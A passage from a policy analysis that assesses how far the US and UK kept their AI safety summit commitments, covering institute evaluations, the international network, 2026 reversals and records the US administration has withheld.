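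This argument holds almost entirely for Britain. The institute has more staff than before, has published far more on loss of control, and names the companies whose models perform poorly. Only the exclusion of bias from its work clearly counts against the argument.

The same evidence is weaker for the US. A total of 40 evaluations measures activity, and could include thorough tests that led a company to delay a launch or a few days with a nearly finished product. Agreements with five developers let the center see more of the industry, but each company can still withdraw. NIST's new programme grades performance rather than safety, and a model that scores very well at writing software may be more dangerous because of that skill.

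The network's survival is also weaker evidence than it seems that the pledges were kept. Members share methods there, as the ministers in Seoul planned, which makes results from different countries easier to compare. But if one member publishes its scores for the newest models and another publishes none, agreeing on how to calculate a score does little to help them compare results.

### What dates from 2025 and what came later

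Only some of the facts that critics cite resulted directly from the 2025 changes: the exclusion of bias from the UK institute's work, the US center's duty concerning foreign regulation, and the US center's narrower goals. The summit texts permit all three.

Other changes had begun earlier, including the gap in joint tests of unreleased American models and the smaller US part in the network's exercises.

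The most serious departures came in 2026, by separate decisions:

- In February the US declined to back the international report, eight months after Lutnick's announcement.
- In June the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing.
- In September the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the UK institute.

The 2025 changes may have made it easier to silence the center, because it has a weaker case for insisting that it must publish now that its goals no longer include the science of AI safety. But the old institute had no more legal protection, and a president could have silenced it just as easily. Lutnick's mandate also did not require secrecy, and the center continued to publish assessments of Chinese models under it.

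The reported halt seems to stem more from a contest over who controls AI testing. Gizmodo reports that the Journal described Trump's June order on AI and security as a win for the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and for Cairncross. Some officials believed the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. The center was expected to keep evaluating models internally. If another agency takes over that work, the US could still be doing what it planned at Bletchley, because the pledges allow for "other relevant institutions". But for most of the network's members, an intelligence agency would be a less natural partner than a standards laboratory.

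### Missing evidence

The table has "unknown" and "probably" in the American column because the administration has not released the relevant records. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September 2026. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework. It refused in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads.

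Britain's record has gaps too, because the government does not publicly discuss the results it shares with allies. It is therefore impossible to confirm how much the UK passes on or what it receives in return. US and UK intelligence agencies have worked together for decades and may well share the results of sensitive tests. In that case, the US could be fully keeping the pledge on sharing without any public sign of it.

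It is also unknown whether the US center tests American models for deception, sabotage or self-copying. A list of the models tested, with the date of each test relative to the model's release and the risks covered, would settle most of the doubtful entries without revealing how to misuse a model.
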